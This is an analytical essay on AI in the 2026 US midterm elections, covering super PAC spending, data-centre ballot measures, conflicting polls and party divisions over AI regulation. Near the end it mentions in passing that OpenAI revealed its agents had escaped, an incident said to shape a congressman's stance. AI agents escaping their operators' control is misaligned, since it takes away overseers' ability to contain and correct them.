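The two main AI networks each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, a policy known as pre-emption. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards.

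| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from a Bloomberg report, which NDTV Profit republished as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First supplied its own total. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites White's tracker, which puts AI super PAC spending lower, at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker's figure leaves out state races, such as the election for governor of Florida, which may explain part of the gap.

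Public First's largest backers also include people who make money from AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on the condition that nobody spend the money on elections. The condition matters legally, but a donation for public education can free up other money for campaigning. A sceptical politician could reasonably see this as a contest between AI companies, even though one side asked for rules that would bind its own donors.

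Public First Action, a group connected to Public First, combined money with something like a scorecard. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, it called on candidates to make their positions on AI clear and had millions of dollars available for those whose answers it favored. The humane technology group's guide covers similar questions, but a candidate can earn only a green mark from it.

### What the money bought

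The largest contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

The opponents of regulation had shown that they could help defeat a prominent enemy, but the winner was not an ally. The campaign against Bores also angered OpenAI employees so much that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned gift of $25 million. Another donor, Ron Conway, distanced himself from the network in October.

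After that, both networks largely avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's main exception was South Carolina, where it and a closely linked super PAC spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

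Leading the Future's 41 victories are less impressive than they look, because most of its general election money went to safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates had a 97% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had an even chance, about 43 would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same pattern for Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

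Public First could claim some allies in the new Congress. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, also won. Public First's money may have put them in Congress, but it didn't persuade them to regulate AI, since both had worked on AI laws before the group helped them.

There are also signs that candidates can benefit from a donor's money without adopting the donor's positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida after publicly supporting state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". Neither had to fear that voters would punish him for disappointing a super PAC, because much of the AI networks' advertising was about subjects such as health care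 and the cost of living, and voters often had no reason to connect a candidate with AI.

Donors may still benefit. A legislator they helped is more likely to take their calls, and stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

### The November results

Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from Republicans. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia had campaigned partly on a moratorium on data centres.

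Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Other trackers count the measures differently.

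Those results show strong local opposition, but they aren't a national sample. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. Opponents also tend to put a question on the ballot where they expect to win. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes, which makes data centres an unusual issue in American politics.

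Many commentators concluded that the Republicans had lost votes because of AI. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler quote a Republican lobbyist who said that the party's promise to beat China in AI "did not resonate at all" where it needed to. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown attacked his Republican opponent over tax breaks for data centres and won a Senate seat.

But most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost. Public First's preference for stronger safeguards didn't protect its Republicans, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Abbott, who had once called for Texas to be the epicentre of AI development, stopped new grid connections for data centres in August 2026 but still lost. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had also become more sceptical of data centres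 and won.

### One per cent or 56 per cent

Polls seem to disagree sharply about how much AI mattered. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar that AI came last in his survey of what drove people's votes, at 1%.

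Both results can be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Someone who voted mainly because of food prices may also have disliked a nearby data centre, and would count towards NBC's 56% but not Cygnal's 1%. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Marquette poll in Wisconsin that found the same combination before the election, with strong opposition to data centres but more concern about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

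The higher figure is also of limited use to someone campaigning on frontier AI. In some accounts the NBC question was about data centres alone, and in others it was about AI and data centres together. In either case, the answers don't distinguish people who worry about losing control of AI from people who worry about their electricity bills. Two-thirds of voters in the same exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. That concern is broader, but the result doesn't show how many of them chose a candidate because of it.

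Earlier in the year, the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* had surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts that might decide control of Congress. It found that 81% favoured regulatory guardrails and 8% wanted no regulation. The sample averaged 283 people per district, far more than a national poll can offer, but the question measured support for regulation, not how important the issue was to voters.

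Politicians may act on their beliefs about why their rivals lost an election, even if those beliefs are wrong. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reported a prediction that Blair Levin, a former Federal Communications Commission official, made in October. He said that if Brown won and Abbott lost, everyone in politics would conclude that the revolt against AI was real. Brown won and Abbott lost. The polling only partly supports that conclusion, but a party can still change its position because of it.

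### Splits in both parties

Republicans disagreed about AI well before the election. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump tried to restrict those laws by executive order, telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and to consider withholding funds. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records objections from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and from Steve Bannon, who later signed the Humans First letter.

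Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went further than most Democrats. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require frontier developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their models before release. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), which opposes the bill, warns that it could lead to the government nationalising a model it considered too dangerous. Hawley also joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on a bill to treat AI systems as products, which would make it easier for people to sue over harm.

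Trump and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected new rules even after the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for a slower pace in September. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to TechRadar's *Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping*. Some conservatives also spent money opposing the position of Humans First. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a Kansas advertisement in which a group called Alliance for a Better Future promoted AI and warned of left-wing politicians who would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican senator the group supported lost.

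Democrats agree more about blaming technology companies than about what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national ban on new data centres. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, opposes the ban because some areas want the investment. Mamo also admitted he didn't think there was yet a "robust policy response" to workers' fears about AI. Party leaders hadn't decided by 1 December whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee chairs were reportedly lobbying against a House panel to protect their own powers.

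Any federal law would need help from Republicans. Democrats have 56 senators, four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Evan Swarztrauber, a technology policy consultant, thought a compromise that pre-empted state laws only on safety testing could win enough support. Safety campaigners would then have to decide whether the federal test was good enough to justify giving up the states' power to require a stricter one.

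### What letters and guides added

The letters had little visible effect on state platforms. Local disputes explain the planks on data centres much better, and party members made the arguments themselves in the Montana Democrats' debate. The voter guides are even less likely to have influenced the platforms, since their makers have published no evidence that a candidate changed position because of one.

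Expert warnings probably had more influence on what politicians said. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction". Anger about data centres alone wouldn't explain that line. It matches the judgement that AI executives endorsed in the 2023 extinction statement, but they had since repeated the warning in essays and interviews, so nobody can trace his words to the statement. Senator Ruben Gallego was also responding to the companies' public appeals in September when he said that Dr Frankenstein was "telling us the monster is escaping".

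The incidents of 2026 had made such warnings easier to believe. Gottheimer's endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" is a clearer case, because he named the letter, but it came two weeks after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped. Without the letter, he might have responded to the incident differently. The letter gave him a specific position to support and may have added nothing more.

Money more obviously affected who ran and who won, especially in primaries, but it was a poor way to get written promises. Super PACs helped candidates whose views they already liked and couldn't rely on other candidates. A public questionnaire might have helped Leading the Future as well as its opponents, because Donalds would have had to state his position before he got the advertisements.

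Campaign money and disputes over data centres have unintentionally given campaigners for frontier AI safety an opening. Many newly elected Democrats have promised to act on AI without saying how. A Democratic group began work in November on how to address voters' concerns about AI before 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). If safety campaigners want the next Democratic platform to include a sentence about independent tests, they should send a draft in 2027 to that group and to the party's likely presidential candidates, and send Republican candidates the same text. The nominees' staff will probably have settled most of the wording by the time delegates meet in the summer of 2028.
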